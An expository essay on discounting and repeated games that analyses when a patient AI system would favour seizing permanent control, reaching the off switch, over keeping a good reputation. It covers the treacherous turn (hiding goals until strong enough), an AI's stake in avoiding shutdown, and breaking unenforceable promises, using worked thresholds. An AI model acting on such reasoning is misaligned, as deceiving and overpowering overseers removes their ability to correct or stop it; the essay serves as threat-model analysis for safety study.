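# When greater patience favors seizing permanent control over keeping a good reputation

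## Discounting, reputation and moves that cannot be undone

In game theory, patience normally favors good behavior. A trader who expects and values years of business with the same partner loses more by cheating today than one who only wants this week's money. It is less clear whether this reasoning applies to an AI system that could end everyone else's ability to respond with a single betrayal.

Suppose an AI system runs shipping for a large company and in return receives computing time each month, which it can use to pursue its own objective. A security flaw gives it one chance to take permanent control of the machines, the money and the off switch, before engineers patch the flaw within the week. If the attempt fails, the operators will shut the system down permanently. A more patient system gives more weight to the computing time it would receive in future months by continuing to work,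 which is a reason to leave the flaw alone. But it also gives more weight to the months it would spend in control, and there may be many more of those. Which effect is larger depends on quantities that the standard theory of cooperation leaves out.

### What a later payoff is worth

Economists describe patience with a discount factor, δ: the weight, between 0 and 1, that an agent gives to a payoff one period later. A payoff two periods away gets the weight δ², and one n periods away gets δⁿ. Nothing in this requires feelings about the future. A system has a monthly δ of 0.9 if it chooses as though it were multiplying next month's payoffs by 0.9 and those of the month after by 0.81. The value today of a stream of payoffs u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on is

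U = u₁ + δu₂ + δ²u₃ + …

If the payoff is u in every period, the discounted sum is V = u/(1 − δ). This follows from V = u + δV, since after the first payoff the agent faces the same endless stream one period later. An endless income of 1 per period is worth 10 to an agent with δ = 0.9 and 100 to an agent with δ = 0.99. The discount rate r is defined by δ = 1/(1 + r), so a low rate means high patience.

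Later payoffs can also count for less because they may never arrive. The company might go bankrupt, or replace the system. Let the hazard h be the chance per period that the stream ends. A payoff n periods away then arrives only if the stream survives n times in a row, which has probability (1 − h)ⁿ. That is the same shrinkage by a constant fraction that discounting produces, so the two simply multiply. Szabó and Fáth, in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a survey of game theory for physicists, fold them into one overall factor, which in the notation used here is

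δ = (1 − h)/(1 + r).

An endless income of 1 is then worth (1 + r)/(r + h), where r is the discount rate and h is the hazard. An agent with a discount rate of 1 percent and a hazard of 4 percent values it at 20.2, and one with a discount rate of 5 percent and no hazard values it at 21. It would be hard to distinguish the two agents by their behavior. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma*, it makes little mathematical difference whether one treats the factor as a discount or as the probability that the game continues.

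That holds only while nobody can change the hazard. The rate r stays the same whatever the agent's circumstances, but the hazard depends on those circumstances, and the agent's actions can change it. The company can unplug a helpful shipping system at any time. It could not unplug one that had taken control, though a rival or an accident might still end that system's control. We therefore need two hazards, h while the agent cooperates and h′ after it has seized control.

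### Cooperation under the threat of punishment

The usual model of the temptation to cheat is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect, and the payoffs (the row player's first) are these:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who defects gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Two self-interested players who meet once will therefore both defect and get 1 each, although they would each get 3 if both cooperated.

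Repetition can change this. Let the players meet every period, and let both follow a strategy that game theorists call the grim trigger: cooperate until the other player defects, then defect forever. A player who always cooperates gets 3 in every period, worth 3/(1 − δ). A player who defects now gets 5 once and then 1 in every later period, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

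3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying through by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. Defecting becomes less attractive relative to cooperating as the player becomes more patient. At δ = 0.3, defecting is worth about 5.4 and cooperating about 4.3. At δ = 0.9, defecting is worth 14 and cooperating 30, and at δ = 0.99 they are worth 104 and 300.

The threat is also credible. Once the other side has switched to permanent defection, the best reply is to defect as well, so neither player gains by calling off the punishment alone. Cooperation depends on the shadow of the future, meaning how much future dealings weigh in a present choice, and patience is only one source of it. An agent that doesn't discount the future (r = 0) will still defect in this game if there is a 60 percent chance each period that dealings end, because its δ is then 0.4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy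 gives the everyday example that customers tend to tip better in local restaurants than in distant ones.

Punishment also has to arrive reasonably soon. In his lecture slides *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don’t Resemble Us*, Conitzer points out that models commonly assume everyone sees a defection at once. He and Catherine Moon studied what happens when the news has to travel through a network, and in experiments on random networks they found a sharp transition between complete cooperation and complete defection. If the victim in the example above takes k periods to notice, the defector collects 5 in each of them, and the condition for cooperation becomes δᵏ ≥ 1/2. For a delay of twelve periods, δ must be at least about 0.944. Enough patience makes up for any finite delay, but the required δ approaches 1 as the delay grows, and no δ below 1 is enough if the punishment never comes.

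The general result behind the example is the folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it. If the same players repeat the same game endlessly and are patient enough, they can sustain any pattern of play that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others can force on that player, because anyone who deviates can expect to be held to that payoff from then on. Szabó and Fáth credit the general versions to James Friedman (1971) and to Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin (1986). The theorem establishes that cooperation is possible but does not predict it, since permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, however patient the players are.

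Cooperation breaks down if the players know which round is the last. If both know that the game ends after round 100, both defect in that round, because no later round is left for punishment. Since both will defect in round 100 whatever happens, defecting in round 99 can't be punished either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Any known upper limit on the number of rounds seems to have this effect. In the encyclopedia's example, a shopkeeper has such a limit because he cannot make more than one sale a second and will not live a thousand years. A constant hazard, meaning the same chance of ending after every round, avoids the problem because another round always remains equally likely.

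In long games with a fixed end, people mostly cooperate until the last few rounds. Szabó and Fáth describe one explanation, from David Kreps and colleagues (1982). If each player thinks there is some chance that the other is a natural cooperator, then a purely self-interested player gains by imitating one. The imitator earns a reputation for cooperating, which leads the other player to cooperate too, and stops imitating near the end, when few rounds remain in which to benefit from that reputation. An observer who watched only the early rounds could not tell the imitator from a natural cooperator.

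### When a defection removes the punisher

Conitzer's one-line version of the folk theorem covers "any game", but the theorem is about repeated games. As Szabó and Fáth define a repeated game, the available actions and their payoffs are the same in every period, whatever happened before. No move can therefore take away the other side's ability to act, so the victim of a defection can always punish it in the next period.

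That is a fair approximation for shopkeepers and trading partners, but not for the shipping system that can reach the off switch. A decisive defection is a breach of cooperation that, if it succeeds, ends the other side's ability to punish. In the calculation above, the punishment was that the defector received only 1 per period ever after. A successful decisive defection replaces that 1 with whatever the defector can get unopposed. If this is more than 3, the inequality fails at every δ, and by a wider margin as δ rises. A decisive defection also lets one player choose which round is the last.

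Stochastic games, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s, can represent moves that cannot be undone. Each game has several states, and the players' actions move it from one to another. An absorbing state is one that the game can never leave. The shipping system faces two absorbing states: permanent shutdown if its attempt to seize control fails, and permanent control if it succeeds. Cooperation is not absorbing, because a system that serves its owners this month can still defect next month.

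A player can also end a game and gain little from it. In the centipede game, two players take turns removing one or two dollar bills from a stack, and the game ends when someone takes two. That player gains one extra dollar, and both players lose the rest of the stack. A decisive defection is like taking two bills and keeping the rest of the stack as well. Whether patience favors a final move therefore depends less on its finality than on what the player holds afterward and for how long.

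The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the AI version of this move its usual name, the treacherous turn, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, excerpted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. An AI system cooperates while it is weak, and more so as it grows more capable, but once it is strong enough it acts on its own objective without warning. In one of his examples, the objective is to make a project's sponsor happy. At first the system can do this only in roughly the intended way, by giving helpful answers and making money. Later it becomes able to put electrodes into the pleasure centers of the sponsor's brain, which serves the objective better, and it may hide this plan until it is strong enough to overcome resistance. *Treacherous Turn*, a page on the AI safety research website the Alignment Forum, describes the change as a capability threshold, above which an agent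 can get more by force than through mutually beneficial trade and can resist operators who try to shut it down.

The turn therefore comes from a change in power, and the system's δ can stay the same throughout. Patience still matters, because a system that cared only about this week would have no reason to spend a year earning trust to use later. This is also why Bostrom distrusts a good record. In his story, researchers observe that smarter systems have been safer and infer that the next will be safer still. Their observation is correct, but a system waiting until it had enough power to turn would have produced the same record.

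In another of his cases, an AI system might be indifferent to its own shutdown if it expects its programmers to build a successor with a similar objective. It might even malfunction in a reassuring way so that the engineers trust the next system more. Shutdown does not end the stream of payoffs for such an agent, so the hazard has to measure the chance that whatever the agent values stops, which may differ from the chance that the agent itself stops.

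### Patience, task length and training

Discussions of how far ahead an AI system "looks" often conflate quantities that can vary independently. The argument about seizing control depends on how much the agent values the future, as measured by the rate r at which later payoffs lose value in its choices. This rate is a preference and implies nothing about skill. For example, a man who saves for his grandchildren may be bad at organizing a kitchen renovation.

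The "time horizon" published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures skill. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, defines the 50 percent version as the time people take to complete software tasks that an AI system solves with 50 percent probability. A horizon of five hours means that the system succeeds about half the time on tasks that take skilled people five hours. It does not mean that the system works for five hours or that it gives any weight to what happens afterward. The first misreading is common enough that METR answers it in the FAQ of *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In a January note, METR (2026) explained that AI systems usually finish the tasks they solve much faster than people do, and that the time horizon represents the amount of human labor they can replace at that success rate.

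The measure is also rough. METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software work, and a preference would probably not vary that much with the kind of task. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents newer METR evaluations, published in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite. Because a takeover is presumably long and difficult, success on such tasks would be evidence about q, the probability that an attempt to seize control works, but it would not show whether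 a system had any reason to try.

Many training algorithms also use a discount factor, usually written γ. In reinforcement learning, a training process scores a system's behavior over a stretch of activity called an episode, then adjusts the system to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The factor γ sets how much credit an action receives for later rewards in the same episode. With γ = 0.99, a reward a thousand steps away counts for about 1/23,000 of its full value. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, that reward is less than two minutes away. With γ = 1, every reward within the episode counts in full, but rewards after it ends count for nothing, so even this setting does not direct the system to value the distant future.

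Engineers choose γ, which describes how the training process assigns credit. The finished system's δ, if it has a stable one, describes the choices it makes in deployment, over months or years that no training episode covered. Training on short episodes might produce a system that is indifferent to everything beyond them, or one with longer-range aims that happened to score well during training. We can't tell which from γ alone.

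## The case that patience restrains a powerful AI

An AI system that nobody can punish may still have a reason for restraint if it expects to keep taking from what people produce for a long time. Taking everything now leaves less to take later, and a patient system gives that loss more weight than an impatient one. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, formalizes this idea using economists' models of bandits and autocrats. He accepts most of the pessimists' assumptions by supposing that the AI is far more capable than people, wants resources and gives no weight to human welfare. In his running example, the AI wants to make as many paperclips as possible and needs zinc, which people own. He then weakens people's position step by step and works out whether the AI would still leave them anything.

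### Sanctions and rivals

Thompson begins with a case in which people can still punish the AI. The AI either buys the zinc at the market price or steals it. If it steals, people decide whether to take the zinc back and impose a penalty, such as a fine or a cap on its electricity. Suppose trading is worth 5 to the AI, unpunished theft 10 and punished theft −3. The AI then trades if it expects punishment. But people will punish the theft only if they would lose less by punishing it than they lose from the theft itself. If they lose 4 from the theft and would lose 6 by punishing it, they let it pass, and an AI that foresees this will steal. Thompson compares such losses to the crime that societies tolerate because stopping all of it would be too expensive. The two sides meet only once, so patience plays no part in this case, and the AI obeys the law only to avoid an immediate penalty.

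Thompson then assumes that the AI can evade or undo any sanction, but that equally strong AIs control the neighboring areas. People can't stop the local AI from stealing, but they can move part of their zinc production to a rival that takes less. The local AI can therefore steal everything or "skim", which means taking little enough that people prefer to stay. If it ever steals everything, they flee for good, and its income falls permanently. The threat is credible because people would be worse off staying with a thief than living under the rival. This is the grim trigger again, with flight as the punishment, and it works only on an AI patient enough to give up a large haul now for a steady income later. It also works only if the rivals compete, since Thompson notes that colluding AIs would leave people with nowhere to go.

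### The monopolist who taxes

People who cannot leave face a monopolist. For this case Thompson draws on the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in 1993 that a bandit who settles in one place has reason to treat his victims better than one who is passing through. A roving bandit takes everything, since the next bandit will take whatever he leaves. A stationary bandit will be collecting again next year, so he takes a regular share and leaves his subjects enough to make work worthwhile. He has what Olson called an encompassing interest in their output, because he has less to take when they produce less.

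Thompson's monopolist has three options. It can buy zinc, which is worth E to it each year. It can tax, which brings in T each year. Or it can plunder, which brings in S the first year but only s in every later year, because people who have lost everything no longer have much reason to produce, or no longer have the means. He assumes that S > T > s > E. With a discount factor of δ, taxing forever is worth T/(1 − δ) and plundering is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). Taxing is at least as good when

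T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ).

Multiplying through by 1 − δ gives T ≥ S − δ(S − s), and therefore

δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

If S = 10, T = 6 and s = 2, the threshold is 4/8, or 1/2. At δ = 0.3, plunder is worth about 10.9 and taxation about 8.6, so the AI plunders. Taxation is worth more at δ = 0.9 (60 against 28) and at δ = 0.99 (600 against 208). The same inequality applies to the choice between stealing and skimming when there are rivals, with T as the yearly income from skimming and s as what remains after people flee.

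The condition can also be understood by treating sparing people as an investment. The AI gives up S − T this year and gets an extra T − s in every later year. In the example, it invests 4 and earns 4 a year, a return of 100 percent. An AI that was certain to stay in power would need very little patience to make that investment, since it would do so unless its discount rate was above 100 percent a year.

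The minimum δ needed to deter plunder rises quickly with the size of the first haul, S. Plunder might bring in much more than one year's production, since people also own machines, buildings and stocks of metal. If S is 100 while T and s stay the same, an AI that refrains from plunder gives up 94 now to gain 4 a year. That is a return of about 4.3 percent, so δ must be at least 0.96. The minimum also rises if plunder does less damage to later output. With S back at 10 and s at 5 instead of 2, the minimum is 0.8, and if the AI could replace people's output entirely, no δ would be high enough.

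Thompson uses comparative advantage to explain why a superintelligence would want zinc from human miners. The AI may be better than people at mining, but computing power it spends on mining is not available for interstellar engineering, and people give up less valuable work when they mine. The AI may therefore gain by leaving the mining to them.

He adds that a monopolist might limit its own power. Historical rulers sometimes did so to encourage their subjects to invest, and an AI that committed to a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its share might get more zinc in the long run. But nobody could enforce such a promise, so people would believe it only to the extent that they thought the AI was patient enough to prefer the extra output to what it could gain by breaking its word.

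### Would a long-lived AI be patient?

Thompson expects a powerful AI to pass this test. Unlike a human ruler, a digital system with backups has no natural lifespan, so nearly all of its existence lies in the future. He infers that it would give future outcomes far more weight than a person would.

That inference also assumes that the AI has a low discount rate r. Backups reduce the hazard h, but they don't change r. A twenty-year-old can expect to live another sixty years and still spend his whole wage on payday. Likewise, a system that could run for a million years might prefer one paperclip now to two next year.

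The argument is stronger if we look at what the AI wants. An objective such as making as many paperclips as possible, with no date attached, gives a paperclip made in a thousand years the same weight as one made today, so its discount rate r is zero. Nobody would have to design patience into such a system, because it would have no preference for sooner over later. This doesn't settle whether training produces objectives of that kind.

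Even with r at zero, patience restrains the AI only if it expects to keep its subjects. The hazard includes the chance that a rival overthrows it, and an AI that expects to fall within the year is like Olson's roving bandit, however many backups it has. With S = 10, T = 6 and s = 2, an AI with r = 0 plunders if its yearly chance of losing power is above 50 percent. With S = 100, it plunders if that chance is above about 4 percent. Patience therefore protects people best when the ruler is secure, and a resistance movement with a reasonable chance of success could make the AI treat everyone worse in the meantime.

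### One meeting and nothing to steal

In the last of Thompson's cases, an extraordinarily strong AI also has no long relationship with the people it takes from. It gets only one chance to take from them, perhaps because many AIs have weak claims to the same zinc. It has no future tax income to protect, so one would expect it to take everything. Thompson draws on Peter Leeson's model of banditry in late precolonial west central Africa, in which the weaker side protects itself by having little worth stealing.

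People move first. If they produce a large surplus, the AI takes it. If they produce only enough for themselves, a raid is not worth the effort, and the AI can either ignore them or pay in advance for zinc, which it cannot steal because they have not produced it yet. Let I be what the AI gets by ignoring them and spending its effort elsewhere, and let E be the value of the zinc it buys, which arrives one period after the payment. If δ is the AI's discount factor, it buys when δE ≥ I, or δ ≥ I/E. If E is 5 and I is 4, δ must be at least 0.8. People then deliver as promised, because the AI could and would take what little they have if they didn't.

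Thompson presents the cases as getting steadily worse for people, but his payoffs don't quite support this. A patient AI that meets people once ends up paying them for their zinc, while the patient monopolist takes its share and pays nothing. This is because people who meet the AI once can refuse to produce, whereas people under the monopolist have no moves in the game. That bargaining power is fragile because it depends on two limits in the model. The game ends when the zinc arrives, so the AI can't take its payment back, and it also can't threaten to hurt people unless they produce more. An AI that no government can restrain could presumably do both.

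### How good is the outcome?

Thompson concludes that an AI will fully plunder people only if they cannot impose credible sanctions, they cannot leave, and the AI is myopic. In his account, the dangerous AI is the one that disregards the future, whereas people who fear a takeover usually imagine one that plans far ahead. If he is right, training AI systems to disregard the long run would remove one of the protections people have left.

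Still, the patient monopolist offers them little. It never trades, whatever its δ, because a year of taxes is worth more to it than a year of trade. Thompson acknowledges that his argument covers slavery. An AI that owned people would give them food, health care and education as far as these increased what it could extract from them over time, and would avoid cruelty that reduced their output, but it would have no such reason to feed someone who would never produce anything.

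The monopolist also already holds power. From the condition on δ, we can predict how it will treat its subjects, but not whether an AI that still trades under the threat of sanctions would want to become a monopolist. Thompson's payoffs suggest that it might. He puts both T and s above E, so if the same figures apply before and after a takeover, even a ruler that had ruined its subjects would take in more each year than it had earned by trading with them.

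### Trade and law while people can enforce them

Writers who expect AI systems to prefer honest trade often have weaker systems in mind. Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, expects AI agents with their own goals to appear before any AI can take over the world by force. People could modify or delete these early agents at will, which would give the agents a reason to hide their goals or try to escape. Barnett suggests giving them some of the legal rights of adults, such as owning property and making contracts, so that they could pursue their goals openly. He credits this idea to a paper by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein. He argues mainly that these rights would make people safer, and he considers them compatible with technical controls.

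His proposal addresses a gap in the argument from patience. A high δ restrains an agent only if good behavior will bring it something later. An AI has no future income from cooperation to lose if it expects its developers to delete or retrain it next month and doesn't care what they do afterward. Property and enforceable contracts would give it such income, and the more patient it was, the less willing it would be to risk that income.

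In the discussion under *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett applies this to an AI that wants only paperclips. He argues that if it had "roughly a human level of capability", theft, fraud and violence would be bad strategies, because they could get it imprisoned or deactivated, and it would then acquire no paperclips. An AI with legal rights could buy or manufacture them instead. He makes an exception for agents that want to steal for its own sake, which he thinks would be rare. His assumption about capability matters more, because it means the authorities can still punish the AI, as in Thompson's opening case.

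A critic in the same discussion replies that an AI without scruples will look for profitable ways around the law, whatever the law permits. Owning property might get it more paperclips than owning nothing, and owning property while secretly releasing a pandemic might get it even more. The critic imagines an AI that could double its wealth by infecting and killing certain people, with a 40 percent chance of getting caught. If it would lose everything when caught, the crime would leave it with an average of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times its present wealth, so it goes ahead.

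Barnett cited the political scientist James Fearon, who argued in 1995 that rational parties go to war because bargaining fails, and that differing values alone are not enough to cause a war. The critic answers that a bargain here would be extortion. People would pay the AI not to release the pandemic, and another AI could make the same demand five minutes later. The critic also believes the main reason people rarely plot such crimes is that nearly everyone wants to fit in, a motive an AI might lack.

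The two disagree largely about enforcement. In the pandemic example, the crime is no longer worthwhile once the chance of getting caught exceeds 50 percent. Barnett's argument is convincing to the extent that the authorities can keep the chance above 50 percent for every harmful scheme an AI might think of. That is plausible for a system of roughly human ability working among many others, but much less so for one that is far better at hiding what it does than people are at detecting it.

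### Reputation without a lasting identity

Finding out that someone cheated is of little use if they can come back under another name. This is a particular problem with AI systems, because the ease of copying that gives Thompson's AI its long life also makes it easy to start again under a new identity.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before, suppose that a player who cheats suffers mutual defection for k periods and then returns under a new name that everyone trusts. The cheater gains 2 now (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in each of the next k periods (1 instead of 3). If k is 1, the loss is worth only 2δ today, which is less than 2 for every δ below 1, so no amount of patience sustains cooperation. If k is 2, cooperation requires δ + δ² ≥ 1, or δ of at least about 0.62. The threshold falls to 1/2 only if mutual defection lasts forever.

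Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model the problem for AI agents that sell services online. Their agent has a rating and a track record, and a good rating attracts more business when the track record is long. In each period the agent either works honestly, earning a fee and choosing how much to spend on quality, or steals part of the money it handles. After stealing, it can restart under a new identity or continue with a damaged rating. The model is meant for blockchain-based markets, where an agent can have a permanent public record without being linked to a legally accountable person or company.

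A good reputation pulls such an agent in two directions. It has more future business to lose, but also more money within reach today. The authors obtain a simple condition for the case where reputations change very slowly, misconduct forces a restart and the market requires no security deposit. Let θ be the share of each dollar of business that the agent can steal, and f the fee it earns on that dollar by honest work. Temptation grows with reputation when

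θ > f/(1 − δ).

The right-hand side is the value of earning the fee forever. Gatta and colleagues set θ at 0.7 and f at 0.06 in most of their simulations. At δ = 0.9 the fees are worth 0.6, less than the agent can steal, so a better reputation makes theft more attractive. At δ = 0.95 they are worth 1.2, and a better reputation makes the agent more careful. The effect of reputation reverses at a δ of about 0.91. When they solved the full model numerically, a higher δ also reduced the range of reputations at which theft was the best choice.

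The harm done by new identities depends on how easily an agent can re-establish itself. Theft was generally less attractive when misconduct forced the agent to start over than when it could keep its old identity with a lower rating, because starting over also destroyed the track record. But an operator who can rebuild a trusted name quickly and easily loses little. A market can compensate by requiring a deposit that the agent forfeits if it steals. Deposits tie up money, though, and honest agents in the model respond to a larger deposit by spending less on the quality of their work.

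In this model, an agent that steals has to return to the same market and attract customers from a worse position than before. Patience favors honesty there because no theft, however large, frees the agent from needing other people's business.

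## The case that patience makes seizing permanent control more attractive

A thief in the online market that Gatta and colleagues model has to go back to work after stealing, perhaps under a new name, but an AI that takes permanent control never has to. Patience makes the loss of the AI's reputation larger, but it raises the value of permanent control by the same factor, since a good reputation and permanent control both bring benefits in every later period. The other losses from making the attempt occur only once, so the more weight the AI gives to later periods, the smaller they become relative to those benefits.

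*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) provides some experimental evidence that patience protects a reputation. Language models played an endless donation game with discount factors of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99, and most cooperated more at the higher factors. But no player could make a move that ended the others' ability to respond, and the argument for seizing control depends on such a move.

### How much patience an attempt requires

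The AI system from the earlier example runs a company's shipping and has one chance to seize control. If it cooperates, it gets computing time worth c every month. If it attempts to seize control, it loses K now and forgoes this month's c. The attempt succeeds with probability q, in which case the system gets v every month starting next month. If the attempt fails, the operators shut the system down and it gets nothing more. We assume for now that the system must act this month or never, and that its hazard is the same whether it cooperates or rules, so a single δ applies to both incomes.

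Cooperating forever is worth c/(1 − δ). The attempt is worth −K + qδv/(1 − δ), where the extra δ appears because the first payoff from control arrives a month late. The attempt is the better choice when

−K + qδv/(1 − δ) > c/(1 − δ).

Multiplying through by 1 − δ gives qδv − K(1 − δ) > c. Collecting the terms in δ gives δ(qv + K) > c + K, and therefore

δ > (c + K)/(qv + K).

Since δ is always below 1, this is possible only if qv, the average monthly income after an attempt (counting failure as zero), is greater than c, the monthly income from cooperating.

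These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has measured these quantities for a real system. Let c = 1, v = 10 and K = 20, so the loss from making an attempt equals the gain from twenty months of cooperation. With a 50 percent chance of success, the threshold is 21/25, or 0.84. With a 5 percent chance, it is 21/20.5, which is above 1, so no level of patience is enough to favor an attempt.

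| δ | Cooperate | Attempt, q = 0.5 | Attempt, q = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | −15 | −19.5 |
| 0.84 | 6.25 | 6.25 | −17.4 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 25 | −15.5 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 475 | 29.5 |

A system with a monthly δ of 0.84 is not especially patient. It gives a payoff one year away only about 12 percent of its full weight, yet it is already indifferent between cooperating and a gamble that costs twenty months' income and fails half the time.

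With the 5 percent chance, patience has the opposite effect. The attempt is worth 25.5 less than cooperation at δ = 0.9 and 70.5 less at δ = 0.99. The reason is clearer if we write the attempt's advantage over cooperation as

(qv − c)/(1 − δ) − (qv + K).

Only the first term depends on δ. Its magnitude grows without limit as δ approaches 1, and it has the same sign as qv − c. Here the two incomes are equal at q = 0.1, so a very patient system would make the attempt if its chance of success were above 10 percent and cooperate if it were lower. The cost K affects only how much patience is needed. If K were 2,000 instead of 20, the threshold for δ at q = 0.5 would rise from 0.84 to about 0.998, which is still below 1.

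Patience therefore favors whichever course brings in more per period in the long run. It restrains the defector in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, whose later income falls from 3 to 1, and Thompson's plunderer, whose income falls from T to s. It favors a decisive defection when the expected income from control is higher than the income from good behavior. Both effects can apply to the same AI. Suppose an AI earns 1 a year from trade and would earn 6 a year from taxing its subjects if it took power. If it is patient enough, it will try to seize power whenever its chance of success is better than one in six, and once in power it will tax people instead of plundering them.

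### An AI that people might switch off

Control could be attractive even if it brought in no more per month, because it might last longer. The preprint *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) studies this case. In its model, the AI earns the same reward every period whether it cooperates or rules, and we can set that reward to 1. While the AI cooperates, people may shut it down permanently, with a hazard of h per period. A takeover subtracts K from the AI's reward once, always succeeds and removes the hazard completely. Because the hazard now depends on what the AI does, δ has to represent only patience, not the chance of shutdown as well.

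Cooperating is worth 1/(1 − δ(1 − h)), and taking over is worth −K + δ/(1 − δ). If the takeover costs nothing, the two are equal when (1 − h)δ² − 2δ + 1 = 0. The AI does better by taking over when its δ is above

(1 − √h)/(1 − h),

which simplifies to 1/(1 + √h). For a hazard of 1 percent per period, the threshold is about 0.91. A higher K raises the threshold, but for any finite cost and any hazard above zero, some δ below 1 is high enough.

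Saklakov also calculates the most reward that the AI would give up to take control. At δ = 0.99 and a 1 percent chance of shutdown per period (h = 0.01), control is worth 99 periods of reward and cooperation 50.25, so the AI would give up as many as 48.75. At δ = 0.9 and h = 0.1, it would give up only about 3.7. At δ = 0.5, it would refuse to take control even if h were 0.5 and the takeover required no other sacrifice, because it would miss a period of reward during the takeover. Saklakov considers such a short-sighted AI less worrying, though it might also be ineffective at long-term tasks.

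The amount the AI would pay depends heavily on the hazard. If we keep δ at 0.99 and lower h from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, the AI would pay about 8 periods of reward instead of 48.75. With no hazard at all, cooperation is worth 1/(1 − δ) and the AI's net gain from taking over is

−K + δ/(1 − δ) − 1/(1 − δ) = −K − 1.

This is negative at every δ. The AI would lose K and one period's reward, then receive the same income as before. In Saklakov's model, then, only the risk of shutdown makes seizing control worthwhile, and patience matters only because a patient AI loses more if people shut it down. His thresholds are consistent with this, since he derives them for h above zero.

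This also affects his argument about peace. He adds a game in which people either trust the AI or try to shut it down first, and he argues that no stable peace is possible if the AI would lose nothing by taking over and both sides know it. But he assumes the AI's incentive to take over is the same whatever people choose. If trusting the AI means never shutting it down, then h is zero, the AI would lose by taking over, and mutual trust is stable. People would have to give up using the off switch and convince the AI that they had. Even that would not be enough if control gave the AI more than cooperation does. With h = 0, v = 10, K = 20 and a takeover that cannot fail, the AI takes over at any δ above 0.7.

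To represent an AI whose values rule out seizing power, Saklakov either makes K enormous or makes the AI's reward very negative once it rules without human approval. He calls these methods equivalent, which is true only if K is infinite. Enough patience overcomes any finite one-time penalty, such as guilt that passes, just as it overcomes the cost of fighting. A lasting objection to being in charge is a stronger safeguard against a patient AI, because an AI that disliked every period of its own rule would have a negative v, and more patience would then make takeover less attractive.

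Because takeover never fails in the model, Saklakov's thresholds are too low for any AI that might lose. But the shutdown hazard in his model also makes takeover attempts with a low chance of success more attractive. In the earlier example with a 5 percent chance of success, no amount of patience made the attempt worthwhile. If the AI also faces a 1 percent monthly chance of shutdown while it cooperates, and none once it rules, the attempt is still the worse choice at δ = 0.99, but at δ = 0.999 cooperation is worth about 91 and the attempt 479.5. This reversal depends on the strong assumption that control, once seized, is perfectly safe forever.

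### Promises that nobody can enforce

People might try to avoid a takeover by letting a young AI grow into a superintelligence in exchange for its promise to spend a large share of its resources on a future they would like. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this idea in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence would have no practical reason to keep such a promise, since nobody could punish it for breaking one. Greater patience makes breaking the promise more attractive. If the promised share is a tenth of v, an AI that keeps the promise gives up v/10 in every period, and the total it gives up, v/(10(1 − δ)), is larger for a more patient AI.

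People sometimes keep promises even when they have nothing more to gain, which Yudkowsky and Soares explain as an evolutionary shortcut. A reputation for honesty is useful among people who will deal with each other again, but its benefits lie far in the future. Natural selection had difficulty producing people who would keep their word only when their long-term reputation was at stake. It more easily produced a general distaste for lying and cheating, which still applies in the last round of a game. Human honor therefore partly substitutes for patience while a reputation still matters, and it can also prevent a betrayal that patience would make attractive.

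Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to get the useful part of honor by calculating when honesty benefits them, and they doubt that training will happen to find the same shortcut evolution did. This is a forecast about training, and it does not follow from the game theory. They accept that weaker AIs may keep deals, especially if developers have trained them to talk like honorable people. But they expect this to stop working once AIs become superintelligent, comparing a weaker AI's promises to promises made at age four, which most adults do not feel bound by.

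In a footnote on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the usual remedy for a known last round, which is to leave the players uncertain about when the game will end. They reply that the end is sometimes obvious, because one side has become too strong for the other to retaliate. European powers made treaties with Native American tribes and broke some of them once the tribes could no longer resist. The East India Company helped Mir Jafar, who commanded Bengal's forces, become Nawab of Bengal, and not long afterward the company was effectively ruling Bengal itself. Yudkowsky and Soares also mention Europeans who mostly kept their treaties and rulers who generously rewarded their foreign supporters. These examples show that some powers betray their allies after becoming dominant, but not how often this happens or whether the more patient rulers were the ones who did it.

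The supplement also considers a case in which an AI company and its own AI both badly need a deal, because a reckless competitor is two months away from building an AI that would destroy humanity and the first AI. Yudkowsky and Soares think the deal would fail even if the first AI could bind its future self, because people could not distinguish a real commitment from a lie or an honest mistake. They compare the company to someone buying a used car for $8,000 from a dealer who knows whether it works. If a working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer and a broken one is worth nothing, the buyer needs to be at least 80 percent sure that the car works, and the dealer's assurances don't help.

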